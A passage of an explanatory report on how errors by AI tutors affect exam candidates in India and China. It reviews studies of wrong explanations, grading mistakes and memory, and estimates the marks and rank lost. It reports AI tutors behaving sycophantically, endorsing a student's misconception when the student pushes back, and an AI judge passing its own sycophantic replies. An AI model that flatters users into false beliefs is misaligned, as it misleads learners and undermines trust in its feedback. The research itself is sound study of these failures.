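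PhysicsWallah also graded only its model's final answers. If simpler matching failed, an AI judge compared the answer with the key and ignored the steps. The model's 93% score on JEE Main 2026 therefore doesn't measure the quality of its explanations.

Developers can reward the reasoning directly. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a checklist for each problem, then trained a small model to score whole solutions against it from 0 to 10. With that score as the reward, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and unchecked operations from 232 to 113. Final answers also became more accurate. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions got longer. About 18% of the solutions that scored 10 out of 10 still had a flaw.

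*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a more detailed checklist that includes typical pitfalls and links each item to a numbered step. A coaching company should find such lists fairly easy to write, because examiners build many wrong options around known pitfalls. For the ball problem, one pitfall would be treating gravity as always acting in the direction of motion.

### Feedback on a student's own work

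Students also ask tutors to check their work. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) studied this in a first-year statistics course in Munich. Seventy students took a 38-question mock exam on a platform that used GPT-4 to comment on their answers. GPT-4 had the questions, model solutions and marking guidelines, so it didn't have to solve anything itself.

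Even so, 167 of the 2,389 comments (7%) contained an error. Errors appeared in about 3% of comments on correct answers (30 comments) and 11% of comments on wrong answers (137 comments), so the students who most needed a good explanation were about four times as likely to get a faulty one.

Two questions produced 64 of the errors. In one, students had to read values from a new table, and GPT-4 kept using an earlier one. The other involved a variable that was 1 for households with children and 0 for households without. GPT-4 explained it as the number of children.

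Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students can easily spot from errors that teach a false concept without students noticing. Ten students wrote 0.3021 euros, and GPT-4 told them that the correct answer was 30 cents. Most would have seen that the two amounts are practically the same, though an unsure student might have been confused. In another comment, GPT-4 added birds and fish to a question about cats and dogs. The explanation of the children variable is more dangerous because it sounds like ordinary statistics, and a beginner could carry the misreading into the next exam. The study doesn't count the two kinds of error separately, so the share of the second kind is unknown.

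The 7% figure could be too high or too low. The researchers used a broad definition that included merely confusing comments, which raises the count. But one researcher screened all the comments and a second checked only those the first had flagged, so the count leaves out any that the first missed.

GPT-4 is also several generations old. According to *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, early models marked physics solutions too generously and didn't consistently penalise flawed logic, while the latest ones can penalise incorrect reasoning strictly. The researchers still want a human to supervise partial credit for flawed work, which is the kind of marking a gaokao candidate would need.

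A better AI model may not help if the solution it marks against is wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested AI graders by giving them deliberately false solutions. In a few cases, all five graders rejected a fully correct answer because it didn't match the false solution. PhysicsWallah found wrong answers in its own question bank, and a tutor that marks against such answers could tell a student to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

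### Single replies and longer conversations

Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTutors*, tested a much wider range of tutoring failures in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They defined 11 categories of harm and ran 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations, most of them five to eight turns long. Ten of the models have downloadable weights and are mostly old. The eleventh, GPT-5 mini, is the closest to what students use. These are its harm rates, averaged over the three subjects:

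| Category | Example of a harmful reply | Single replies (%) | Conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Does the thinking, so the student retains little | 58 | 89 |
| Epistemic | Gives claims with no reasons or sources | 22 | 57 |
| Metacognitive | Removes the student's need to check their own work | 71 | 94 |
| Motivational | Encourages shortcuts | 35 | 95 |
| Developmental and equity | Is too complex or too easy for the student | 31 | 76 |
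| Instructional alignment | Drifts from what the task should teach | 20 | 73 |
| Behavioural | Completes an assignment for the student | 31 | 82 |
| Ethical | Blurs whose work it is | 28 | 83 |
| Informational | States something false or misleading | 8 | 3 |
| Reflective | Never invites the student to question the answer | 59 | 90 |
| Pedagogical relationship | Encourages dependence on the AI | 15 | 91 |

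Only the informational row is mainly about false content. Under the other rows, even a correct reply can count as harmful. For example, if a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2, and the tutor says no and gives the full solution, Hazra and colleagues call the reply unsafe because it leaves the student nothing to work out.

Across all models, the average for the pedagogical relationship category rose from 17.7% in single replies to 77.8% in conversations, while informational harm fell from 60.5% to 11.9%. The researchers think the extra context helped the models stay accurate even as they taught worse.

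But the conversations differed from the single questions in more than length. The researchers wrote them so that the student pushed harder and harder for a bad reply, and an AI filter kept only those likely to produce one. Some of the change must come from that pressure, and the drop in false content could also come from the different questions. The rates measure how tutors behave with a student trying to avoid work, and tutors would probably score much better in ordinary conversations.

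Larger models weren't reliably safer. In single replies, the largest of four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 beat the smallest on only 17 of 33 combinations of subject and category. A student who switches to a bigger model for its accuracy may get no better teaching.

### Tutors that agree with the student's mistake

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The wording of a student's question can trigger it. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) tested five OpenAI models, all now old, and found that their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by up to 15 points when the student mentioned the right one. Asking "I got B, is that right?" is therefore riskier than asking "What is the answer?", particularly for a student who is wrong.

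One likely cause of tutors agreeing with students' mistakes is training on people's ratings, since people tend to like replies that agree with them. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested how tutors respond when a student pushes back against a correction. In each dialogue, the student states a common misconception, the tutor replies, and the student objects. The study evaluated only the tutor's reply to that objection.

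The student objects by bringing up an advanced topic where the claim might hold, saying their notes agree with them, or begging the tutor not to say they're wrong again. In one dialogue, the student says the solution of x² = 9 is x = 3. GPT-5.2 starts to correct this, since −3 also works. The student then mentions complex analysis, and GPT-5.2 agrees that x = 3 is the correct solution in that setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 insists on both solutions when given the same objection.

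Over 4,529 usable replies, the tutors endorsed or blurred the misconception 14.1% of the time. The two models had almost the same overall rate but different weaknesses:

| Student's objection | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced topic | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Notes or teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea for reassurance | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Chemistry had the highest rate of the six subjects, at 17.5%. When a hesitant student brought up an advanced chemistry topic, Claude gave in 22 out of 42 times.

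The true rate of sycophancy may be higher than 14.1%. GPT-5.2 and Claude both judged the replies, and the researchers settled every disagreement themselves. GPT-5.2 passed all of its own replies, including 322 that were finally labelled sycophantic. The researchers also checked 98 replies that both models had passed and judged 10 of them to be sycophantic. If that sample is typical, the overall rate is about 23%. However, the researchers labelled 520 of the 530 disputed replies as sycophantic, so they may simply have been strict.

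Kasneci and Kasneci accept the objection that a gentle answer keeps a discouraged student working, and they don't count warmth or tact as a failure as long as the tutor still corrects the mistake. They also acknowledge that their dialogues are artificial, that two models can't represent all tutors, and that they haven't shown any effect on learning.

A tutor should follow an exam candidate's notes on conventions but correct factual errors in them. For example, physics textbooks often define work in thermodynamics as work done by the gas, while chemistry textbooks define it as work done on the gas, which reverses the sign of the work term in the first law. The tutor should use the convention in the student's book. But if the notes say that a gas always cools when it expands, the tutor should say that this is wrong, because a gas can expand at constant temperature if it takes in enough heat.

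## Whether students notice errors and what they learn from them

If a tutor tells a student that a gas always cools when it expands, the student may spot the mistake and look for a better explanation, losing a few minutes. In most experiments people catch only a minority of errors, but the results conflict on how much the missed ones harm learning.

### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics, put it in an online course much like those on Coursera, and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics learners were studying. A control group used the chatbot without the errors.

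The 177 participants were college students and adult learners. They worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot anything, and they could also use an online textbook and a search engine. Each reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports. The button and the bonus gave participants much more reason to suspect errors than a student working alone at home would have.

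*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), an account from Li's university, reports that learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who met errors answered an average of 25% to 30% of the practice problems correctly, compared with 60% to 66% for the control group on the same problems. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence that they could succeed.

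Some learners who didn't report an error still got the problem right. If those who reported one made up 15% of the total and then did as well as the control group, at about 63%, the rest must have scored about 21% to bring the average down to 27.5%. On that rough estimate, learners who didn't report an error gave about two-thirds fewer right answers than they otherwise would have.

Errors reduced accuracy more among learners who knew less about statistics. They also reduced it more among women, for reasons that are unclear. Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Many JEE and NEET candidates study in English as a second language, so they may well be less likely to report errors too.

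The textbook and search engine didn't help much because learners often saw no reason to open them. Many compared the chatbot's reply with what they already knew, and looked further only if the two conflicted. But a beginner who has never met the standard deviation will find no conflict with any definition of it. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did because it was fluent and confident. Learners who trusted it less correctly reported more errors. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, a follow-up on chatbots that express doubt, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) also mention mental overload and a preference for short-term gains.

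Li suggests introducing chatbots only once students know the basics of a concept and are preparing for a test. By this reasoning, an AI tutor would be safer for exam candidates who are revising a chapter than for those learning it for the first time.

### Errors that students miss or excuse

Students' accounts are a poor guide to how many errors they miss. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students mostly described invented references and facts. The researchers suspect that students report these most because they are easy to check, and that students miss subtler errors in complex or unfamiliar subjects. A student can search for a book and find that it doesn't exist, but has no equally quick way to check for a wrong step in an argument about electric fields.

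The feedback on the Munich statistics exam contained errors of this harder kind. GPT-4 misread the variable for children, and in eight comments it treated an ordinal variable as purely nominal, ignoring the order of its categories. Herklotz and colleagues think an error that students confidently notice could even strengthen their learning, because they spend longer on the question.

Making an explanation longer or shorter doesn't reliably help people catch its errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants judged answers using explanations of different lengths, and length alone did not reliably affect their accuracy. They were much more likely to be right when the explanation was right, and they often repeated its mistake when it was wrong.

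Even a student who catches a mistake may not become more careful. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) reports how computer science students reacted to tutors they believed to be human or AI. Students who noticed a mistake thought less of the tutor, but they usually excused the mistake or played it down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. One student wrote that some code removed everything except strings from a list, when it actually removed the strings, and the AI tutor accepted this answer. The student discovered the error only when reading the tutor's example answers, and said it was expected because AI doesn't remember much.

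### Wrong answers marked right

That student had a wrong answer approved, which may be the hardest kind of error to notice. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of error in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois. Students described in plain English what a piece of Python code did, and an automatic grader marked each description right or wrong. The grader was about 87% accurate, statistically indistinguishable from the teaching assistants.

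To produce more grading mistakes, the researchers secretly set two practice problems to be marked right and two to be marked wrong, whatever the student wrote. The students then answered slightly changed versions, for example with "greater than" in place of "less than". After exclusions, 36 students did this in an online survey and 29 did it in interviews, where they also explained their thinking.

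These are the researchers' estimates for students whose practice answer was wrong:

| Outcome | Survey, marked wrong | Survey, marked right | Interview, marked wrong | Interview, marked right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised that their answer was wrong | 75% | 20% | 73% | 37% |
| Got the changed version right later | 37% | 16% | 40% | 29% |

The students had the means to catch the mistake, because the screen showed correct example answers whatever mark the grader gave. In the survey, students whose wrong answers had been marked right typically looked at the feedback for about seven seconds. Many interviewees skipped or skimmed it, and said they did the same with homework. Others read the examples and decided their own answer was similar enough, even when it described different behaviour.

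Students often kept their original mistake after a wrong answer was marked correct. They went on to get the changed version of the question wrong 91 times. In 60% of those cases they repeated the mistake or added new ones, and in 26% they improved the answer without fixing everything. In the remaining 14%, their answer would have been right for the practice version, perhaps because they had memorised the example answer.

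Stronger students were worse at recognising these errors. In the survey, students who expected an A in the course caught about 18% of wrong answers marked right, compared with 28% for the others. Their estimated accuracy on the changed version fell from 45% to 19%, while the other students' fell from 24% to 11%. The researchers suspect that stronger students felt more confident in their wrong answers. If so, strong students who ask an AI tutor to check a solution may be particularly easy to mislead.

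Marking right answers wrong harmed students differently from false approval. Their later accuracy hardly changed in the interviews, but in the survey it fell from 67% to 36%, a larger fall than after false approval. All but one of the 23 wrong later answers still showed that the student understood the code. Students had usually reworded a good answer until it was too vague for the grader. A multiple-choice exam wouldn't penalise vague wording, but a written exam such as the gaokao might.

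The study was small, and the researchers couldn't randomly decide who would write a wrong answer. They adjusted for differences such as the student's confidence and the particular question, but other differences may remain. Seventeen of the 36 survey participants said they had noticed grading mistakes and not reported them, so the researchers excluded these participants from the recognition estimates. The 15% figure for the statistics chatbot may be too low because students didn't report every error they noticed, although those researchers paid people to report errors.

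### Wrong feedback that still helped

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) got a much more reassuring result in *When LLMs Hallucinate*. In a preregistered trial, they randomly assigned 252 learners on an online mathematics platform to four groups. Each learner did 12 problems covering three learning objectives. One group got language model feedback that was always correct, a second got feedback that contained errors half the time, a third got feedback that always contained errors, and a fourth got no feedback.

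Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more from pre-test to post-test than learners with no feedback, as did learners whose feedback was always right. Those whose feedback was wrong half the time didn't improve significantly, which is odd if errors simply do harm in proportion to their number.

The always-wrong group was also more confused than the no-feedback group and spent longer on the problems. Learners rated feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that people noticed something was wrong, thought harder about the problems, and learned from the effort. The results fit that explanation, but the trial didn't test it separately from other explanations.

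The pre-test and post-test used the same questions, so learners could improve by working out those particular answers without being able to solve new problems. Repetition alone can't explain the difference between groups, because the learners without feedback also saw the same questions twice. The researchers don't say in their summary whether the platform also showed correct answers or told learners if an attempt was right. If it did either, learners could have corrected the false feedback as they went.

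The summary also contradicts itself on how useful learners found the feedback. It reports that the always-wrong group rated it more useful than the other two feedback groups did, but also that usefulness ratings declined as errors increased. The usefulness result is therefore best ignored.

*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for school-level mathematics. Participants practised with different kinds of help, then answered similar new questions without help. They learned more from explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers than from seeing only the correct answer, though less than from correct explanations. Because the final questions were new, remembering particular answers can't explain this result.

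In the researchers' first experiment, which had 1,200 participants, people who got an explanation also saw the correct answer. If the second experiment worked the same way, participants could have found errors in an explanation by comparing it with the answer. The researchers also found that people in the first experiment improved by adopting the strategies they saw. An explanation that uses the right equation but gives 7 × 8 as 54 still demonstrates a useful strategy, while one that applies a false rule about gravity demonstrates a bad one.

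### Why the results conflict

The frequency of errors could explain part of the conflict. A learner who gets nonsense 12 times in a row has good reason to stop believing the tutor, while one who gets mostly good answers has little reason to suspect the next one. The lack of significant improvement in the half-wrong group fits this idea, but it is weak evidence. Each group had only about 63 learners, so a real gain could have failed to reach statistical significance.

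Actual AI tutors make errors far less often than the tutor in either of the harsher conditions. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors in a UK classroom trial checked 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, and found factual errors in five, or about one in 700. In one draft, LearnLM asked a student to show how they had found that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the human tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Many tutoring messages are short prompts like that one, which give fewer chances for error than a full JEE solution, so the error rate per solved problem could be much higher.

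When a tutor makes fewer errors, students learn fewer false ideas, but they may find each error harder to catch. If a tutor gets 2% of solutions wrong, a student who checks every solution perfectly will find, on average, one error in every 50 checks. The student could reasonably stop checking long before the next one. No study here varied the error rate across the range that matters for current tutors, say 0.1% to 5%, so nobody knows how quickly students' attention falls as tutors improve.

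How visible errors are probably matters more than how many there are. Li and colleagues planted factual errors that sounded plausible to beginners. Arithmetic slips like those Kumar and colleagues studied are easier to find, especially next to a correct answer. But people who aren't looking for a problem can miss even a visible wrong number. Jake Hofman, who worked with Kumar and colleagues, has described an experiment in which people used AI search to choose between pairs of cars. When a reply contained a wrong number, people "basically didn't notice", and many chose the wrong car.

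Both the statistics study and the mathematics trial found that prior knowledge helps people recognise false explanations. But in the programming study, stronger students were worse at spotting false approval of their own answers, presumably because the approval agreed with what they believed. Prior knowledge seems to protect students when the tutor contradicts it, which can't happen when the student and the tutor share a mistake.

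The studies also tested learners at different times. In the statistics study, learners answered the practice problems while they still had the chatbot, so some of the drop from over 60% to under 30% may come from people copying a wrong answer without learning it. The mathematics studies tested people afterwards, without the tutor, which is closer to exam conditions. The statistics study may therefore overstate how much false knowledge learners would bring to an exam.

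Access to correct answers seems to be the best single explanation, though no study has tested it directly. A candidate who checks the tutor's solution against a reliable answer key resembles Kumar and colleagues' participants, and may lose little from a bad explanation. A candidate learning a new topic from the tutor alone is closer to the learners in the statistics study. An answer key helps only if the error changes the final answer, so it wouldn't expose the false gravity rule on the problem where that rule gave the correct answer of 30 m/s.

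### How corrections work, and when they don't

A student who misses an error may get a correction later from a teacher or a mock exam. In a 2001 study by Butterfield and Metcalfe, people answered questions, rated their confidence and then saw the right answers. They were most likely to correct the mistakes they had felt surest about, which psychologists call the hypercorrection effect. Butterfield and Metcalfe had expected those mistakes to be the hardest to correct.

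The hypercorrection effect seems fairly robust. *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010) reports that delaying the correction didn't reduce it, and *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) extended the research from trivia to a college horticulture course. This is encouraging for a candidate who confidently believes something false from an AI tutor and then loses marks for it in a mock exam, because the surprise may help them remember the right answer.

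Correcting a student's error may not fix it permanently. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) tested people on science questions in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*. After a week, people were still more likely to have corrected the errors they had made confidently than their other errors, but some of the old errors had come back. A single correction several months before an exam may therefore not be enough.

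The correction also has to be true. Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, asked Columbia University students general-knowledge questions. After each answer, the students saw a word in red for two seconds and had to learn it. The word was either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. At the end, the students answered every question again, this time giving the answer they believed was true.

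In two of the experiments, with 24 and 40 students, the researchers didn't reveal which red words were false. In another, they immediately revealed which were false and supplied the true answer. The table gives the percentage of true answers at the end.

| First answer | Red word | Not told, 24 students | Not told, 40 students | Told immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | True | 56 | 42 | 63 |
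| Wrong | False | 2 | 3 | 55 |
| Right | False | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| Right | True | 99 | 95 | 97 |

The 2% and 3% are less dramatic than they look, because those students had been wrong from the start and hadn't seen the right answer. They would probably have done badly without any red word. The more important finding is that the more confident students had been in a wrong answer, the better they remembered its replacement, even when the replacement was also false. A candidate who is sure of a mistaken idea and asks a tutor about it could therefore replace it with another mistaken idea and remember the new one well.

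Students who already knew the right answer usually kept it after false feedback, but less often than after true feedback. In the larger experiment, 87% gave the true answer at the end, compared with 95% after true feedback. Students who didn't already know the answer lacked this protection, but an immediate correction reversed most of the harm, raising their final score to 55%.

### Wrong options that students remember as facts

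Multiple-choice practice can teach false facts even without AI. Test writers design the wrong options, which psychologists call lures, to look attractive. *The positive and negative consequences of multiple choice testing* (2005) reports that practice tests improved people's results on a later test, but that people who had read more lures also gave more of them as answers. The researchers had warned them not to guess, but this did little to help people who thought they knew the answer.

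*Memorial Consequences of Answering SAT II Questions* (Marsh, Agarwal and Roediger, 2009), which used retired questions from an American admissions test, attributes this harm to students choosing a wrong option and then believing it. Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007) likewise attribute it to faulty reasoning rather than to the wrong option becoming familiar. If they are right, an AI tutor could make the problem worse by arguing persuasively for a wrong option. This seems reasonable, but the experiments didn't involve AI explanations.

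Marsh, Roediger and colleagues conclude that the benefits of practice tests still outweigh the harm of learning some false facts. The chapter *Learning from the Test* (2014) compares several remedies and favours the simplest, telling students the correct answers afterwards. *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects* (2008) supports the same advice. But in the true/false experiments in *Sorry, Am I Intruding?*, some participants later repeated false statements that the researchers had corrected, though at a fairly low rate.

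The hypercorrection effect doesn't help a student who never gets a correction, so a false idea the student believes may last until the exam. A mock exam can correct it, but only if a question depends on the false idea and the student reads the solution. The student may not read it, since students in the programming study tended to skip the feedback on answers marked right. A false rule that produces a correct answer could therefore go uncorrected through many mock exams.

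The false idea might fade on its own. *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests* found that a week's delay reduced both the benefits of practice tests and the tendency to repeat wrong answer options, though both remained. A JEE candidate may study a chapter a year or more before the exam. No study here follows learners who received wrong AI explanations to an exam even a few months later, and the longest delay in any memory experiment described above is one week. Over a year, the student might forget the error, or forget the correction and go back to the error.

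## How a wrong explanation can cost marks and rank

A single false belief that costs a NEET candidate five marks can also cost several thousand places in the crowded parts of the ranking.

### The arithmetic of negative marking

With +4 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, as in JEE Main and NEET, a candidate whose chance of being right is *p* earns on average

4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

This is above zero whenever *p* is more than 0.2, so a student gains marks on average by answering any question on which the chance of being right is better than one in five. A blind guess among four options has a one in four chance, which is just above that threshold.

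The last column shows the same question without the penalty.

| The candidate | Chance of being right | Average marks | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| Has correctly ruled out two options | 50% | 1.5 | 2 |
| Has correctly ruled out one option | 33% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Guesses blindly | 25% | 0.25 | 1 |
| Leaves a blank | – | 0 | 0 |
| Is sure of a wrong option | 0% | −1 | 0 |

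A candidate who is sure of a wrong option scores one mark less than a candidate who knows nothing and leaves the question blank, and 1.25 marks less on average than one who knows nothing and guesses. The misinformed candidate can't tell that they should skip the question, because someone who feels 95% sure of an answer expects to earn 3.75 marks from it.

A candidate who would otherwise have known the answer ends up five marks worse off, because they miss the four marks for a correct answer and lose one more as a penalty.

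Totals can fall below zero. In a judgment, the Supreme Court of India (2024) mentioned 1,563 NEET candidates whose scores ranged from −20 to 720 after they received extra marks for lost exam time. A candidate who guessed blindly at all 180 questions would score 45 on average. A negative total means more than four wrong answers for every right one, which is worse than blind guessing would produce on average, though some candidates who guess a lot will score below zero through bad luck alone.

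If a false rule leads to a result that isn't among a multiple-choice question's four options, the candidate can tell that something is wrong. The options often include the answer that a common misconception produces, but they are less likely to include the result of an unusual mistake by an AI model. JEE Main's numerical questions have no options, so candidates get no such warning.

### A rough estimate of the marks lost

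The total loss over a period of preparation is roughly

questions asked × error rate × share unnoticed × share still believed on exam day × chance that the exam tests the point × 5 marks

Take a candidate who asks an AI tutor 2,000 questions, or five to six a day for a year. The tutor gets 3% of them wrong, and the candidate misses 85% of the errors and still believes 30% of those on exam day. Each false belief has a 2% chance of coming up in the exam. The average loss is then

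2,000 × 0.03 × 0.85 × 0.30 × 0.02 × 5 ≈ 1.5 marks

The next table repeats the calculation with a lower and a higher error rate.

| Error rate | Wrong explanations | Unnoticed | Still believed | Exam questions affected | Marks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 3% | 60 | 51 | 15.3 | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| 15% | 300 | 255 | 76.5 | 1.53 | 7.7 |

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because several inputs are guesses. The five marks come from the exam rules. Researchers have measured error rates, and each of the three in the table is plausible for some model a student might use. But those measurements don't count right answers with faulty explanations as errors.

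The 85% comes from the statistics chatbot with planted errors, and a candidate who checks every solution against an answer key should miss fewer errors. The table also uses 85% in every row, but a student whose tutor is wrong on 15% of questions would probably become suspicious, so the 7.7 marks may be too high.

The 30% share is an assumption. It should be close to zero for the many errors that are arithmetic slips, because students learn no general rule from them. A false rule about gravity could last much longer, especially if it keeps giving right answers in practice.

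The 2% is also a guess, and it may be too low. NEET has 180 questions. If each tested one point and every point were equally likely to appear, a 2% chance would imply a syllabus of 9,000 separate points. The same calculation for JEE Main's 75 questions gives 3,750. Real questions often depend on several points, and candidates tend to ask about the kinds of questions in past papers, so the points they ask about are more likely than average to come up. If the chance is 10%, the middle estimate rises from 1.5 marks to 7.7.

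There seems to be no public figure for how many questions a typical candidate asks. A candidate who asked 30 questions an evening for 300 evenings would ask 9,000, and the middle estimate would be a loss of about 6.9 marks.

All of these losses are relative to a tutor that makes no mistakes. A comparison with having no tutor must also count the correct explanations. On the same assumptions, the candidate gets 1,940 of these, remembers 30% of them and meets 2% of those in the exam, or about 12 questions. If the candidate would otherwise have left those questions blank, the correct explanations gain them about 47 marks. They lose about 0.3 marks from wrong explanations on questions they would also have left blank.

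The figure of 47 marks is surely too high, because the candidate could have learned much of the material from a book or a teacher, and reading a solution doesn't replace practice at solving problems. Still, at an error rate of 3%, wrong explanations alone seem a better reason to find a more accurate AI tutor than to stop using AI tutors.

### Why few candidates lose the average amount

The loss of 1.5 marks is an average, and individual candidates would lose either nothing or a multiple of five marks. In the middle case, a candidate enters the exam with about 15 false beliefs, each with a 2% chance of affecting one question. If those chances are independent, 74% of such candidates lose nothing, 23% lose five marks, and 3–4% lose ten or more.

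The losses are even more uneven if one false belief affects several questions. A candidate who believes that a gas always cools when it expands could lose marks on questions about a slow expansion at constant temperature, a gas that expands as it is heated at constant pressure, and an ideal gas that expands into a vacuum without changing temperature. Thermodynamics is part of both physics and chemistry, so all three questions could appear in the same exam, and the candidate could lose 15 marks.

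Suppose instead that each false belief has only a 0.5% chance of coming up, but affects four questions when it does. The average loss is still 1.5 marks, but about 93% of candidates lose nothing and the other 7% lose at least 20 marks each.

A student with limited time for checking should therefore spend it on explanations of basic concepts. A wrong definition of work or acceleration can lead to mistakes throughout mechanics, while a multiplication error in one long calculation probably won't affect other problems.

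### From marks to rank

How far lost marks lower a candidate's rank depends on how many other candidates have nearly the same score. The National Testing Agency publishes some of these counts for NEET, and the table below uses those in NDTV's *NEET UG Re-Exam Result 2026 Out* (2026) and *NEET UG Result 2025* (2025). The last two columns are averages, calculated as if candidates were evenly spread within each band.

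| Year | Score band | Candidates | Candidates per mark | Places lost with 5 marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 600–649 | 8,668 | 173 | 870 |
| 2026 | 500–599 | 80,620 | 806 | 4,000 |
| 2025 | 601–650 | 1,259 | 25 | 130 |
| 2025 | 551–600 | 10,658 | 213 | 1,100 |
| 2025 | 501–550 | 39,521 | 790 | 4,000 |
| 2025 | 451–500 | 69,503 | 1,390 | 7,000 |

In the 500–599 band in 2026, the estimated average loss of 1.5 marks lowers a student's rank by about 1,200 places. The drop is about 200 places at the low estimate of 0.3 marks and about 6,200 at the high estimate of 7.7 marks.

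This band matters because it is probably where many candidates compete for a cheap medical education. Careers360 (2025) counted more than 55,600 government seats on the main medical degree. In 2026, 10,160 candidates scored 600 or more and 90,780 scored 500 or more, so if government seats had been allocated strictly by marks, the last one would have gone to someone who scored between 500 and 600. In 2025, it would have gone to someone who scored just below 500, where the ranking was even more crowded.

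However, seats depend on more than marks. India reserves some for disadvantaged groups, and state authorities fill their own quotas separately from the national one. Each candidate therefore competes within several shorter lists, and a fall of 4,000 places nationally means a smaller fall in each. For someone safely above or below every relevant cut-off, the fall may change at most the choice of college.

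Candidates are even more crowded together below 500 marks. More than a million of the 1.12 million candidates who qualified in 2026 scored under 500. They share fewer than 500 possible scores, so there are at least 2,000 candidates per mark on average. Losing five marks there would lower a candidate's rank by 10,000 places or more, though most of these candidates are well below the score needed for a government medical seat.

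Kumari (2026) reports in *NEET UG 2026 data reveals major shifts* that the qualifying mark for unreserved candidates rose from 144 in 2025 to 213 in 2026. That 69-mark change is far bigger than any loss in the estimate, but an easier or harder paper affects everyone who sits it, so it changes ranks much less than marks. An AI tutor's mistake affects only its users. If every candidate used the same tutor and learned the same false rule, they would all lose the marks and their ranks would barely change. The candidates who lose rank are mainly those whose tutor is worse than their competitors', which could include those who can't afford a better one.

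At the very top of JEE Advanced, five marks make little difference to rank. In the 2026 results, the candidates ranked third and fourth both scored 319 out of 360, and those ranked sixth and seventh both scored 314. A score of 280 earned rank 77, so between 314 and 280 each mark was worth about two places.

The official results don't include score bands for the rest of the list, but they are enough for a minimum estimate. Among general-category candidates without a disability, 15,530 qualified, each with at least 92 marks. The top score was 330, so this group alone averages about 65 candidates per mark. The true average is higher because the common list also includes candidates from other categories who reached 92. Losing five marks therefore lowers a candidate's rank by at least 325 places on average, and probably by far more near the bottom of the list. Those places matter because only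 about one in three qualifying candidates gets an IIT seat, according to the Hindustan Times's *JEE Advanced 2026* (2026).

JEE Advanced also has a minimum score in each subject. For the common list in 2026, it was 8 marks out of 120. A general-category candidate with 120 marks overall and 12 in chemistry would have qualified comfortably on the total. If that candidate had lost five more chemistry marks because of one misconception, their chemistry score would have been 7, and they would not have made the list.

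### The lack of documented cases

No news report seems to describe a candidate who lost marks in JEE, NEET or the gaokao because of a wrong AI explanation, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The National Testing Agency publishes an answer key, as Careers360's *NEET UG Answer Key 2026 (OUT) LIVE* (2026) describes. Candidates can use it to find out which questions they got wrong, but not where they picked up the mistake. A candidate who asked a chatbot about electric fields in October is unlikely to connect that conversation with a wrong answer the following May.

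The closest report, *ШІ може погіршити ваші результати на іспиті* (InternetUA, 2026), covers AI use during an exam rather than wrong explanations from a tutor. The article, from a Ukrainian news site, describes a University of Eastern Finland study of an exam in which students could use AI if they declared it. Of 891 students in a research methods course, 159 declared using it. Those who handed a task to the AI and lightly edited the result averaged 3.8 marks out of 6 for data analysis, compared with 4.6 for students who used no AI and 5.5 for those who wrote their own answer first and then asked the AI what was missing.

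These students had the AI beside them during the exam, so their marks don't measure the effect of false beliefs picked up over months of study. The researchers largely blame answers that were fluent but generic and ignored the course materials, which the marking scheme rewarded students for using. Students also chose how to use the AI, and stronger students may have chosen differently from weaker ones. The article also reports that AI users as a whole scored higher than non-users, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that handing the task to the AI was the most common approach.

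A coaching company that runs both an AI tutor and mock exams is well placed to find real cases. It can store what the tutor told each student and which options that student later chose. It could then check whether students who had read a wrong explanation chose the matching wrong option more often than similar students who hadn't. The results would also replace the guesses in the estimate with measurements, at least for mock exams.

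## What happens when students let AI do the work

The estimate of 1.5 lost marks doesn't include the effect of missed practice. In the falling-ball problem, a student working alone has to choose which direction is positive, pick an equation and check the answer. A student who pastes the problem into a chatbot skips these steps and still has a correct solution to hand in.

### A Chinese county takes up AI

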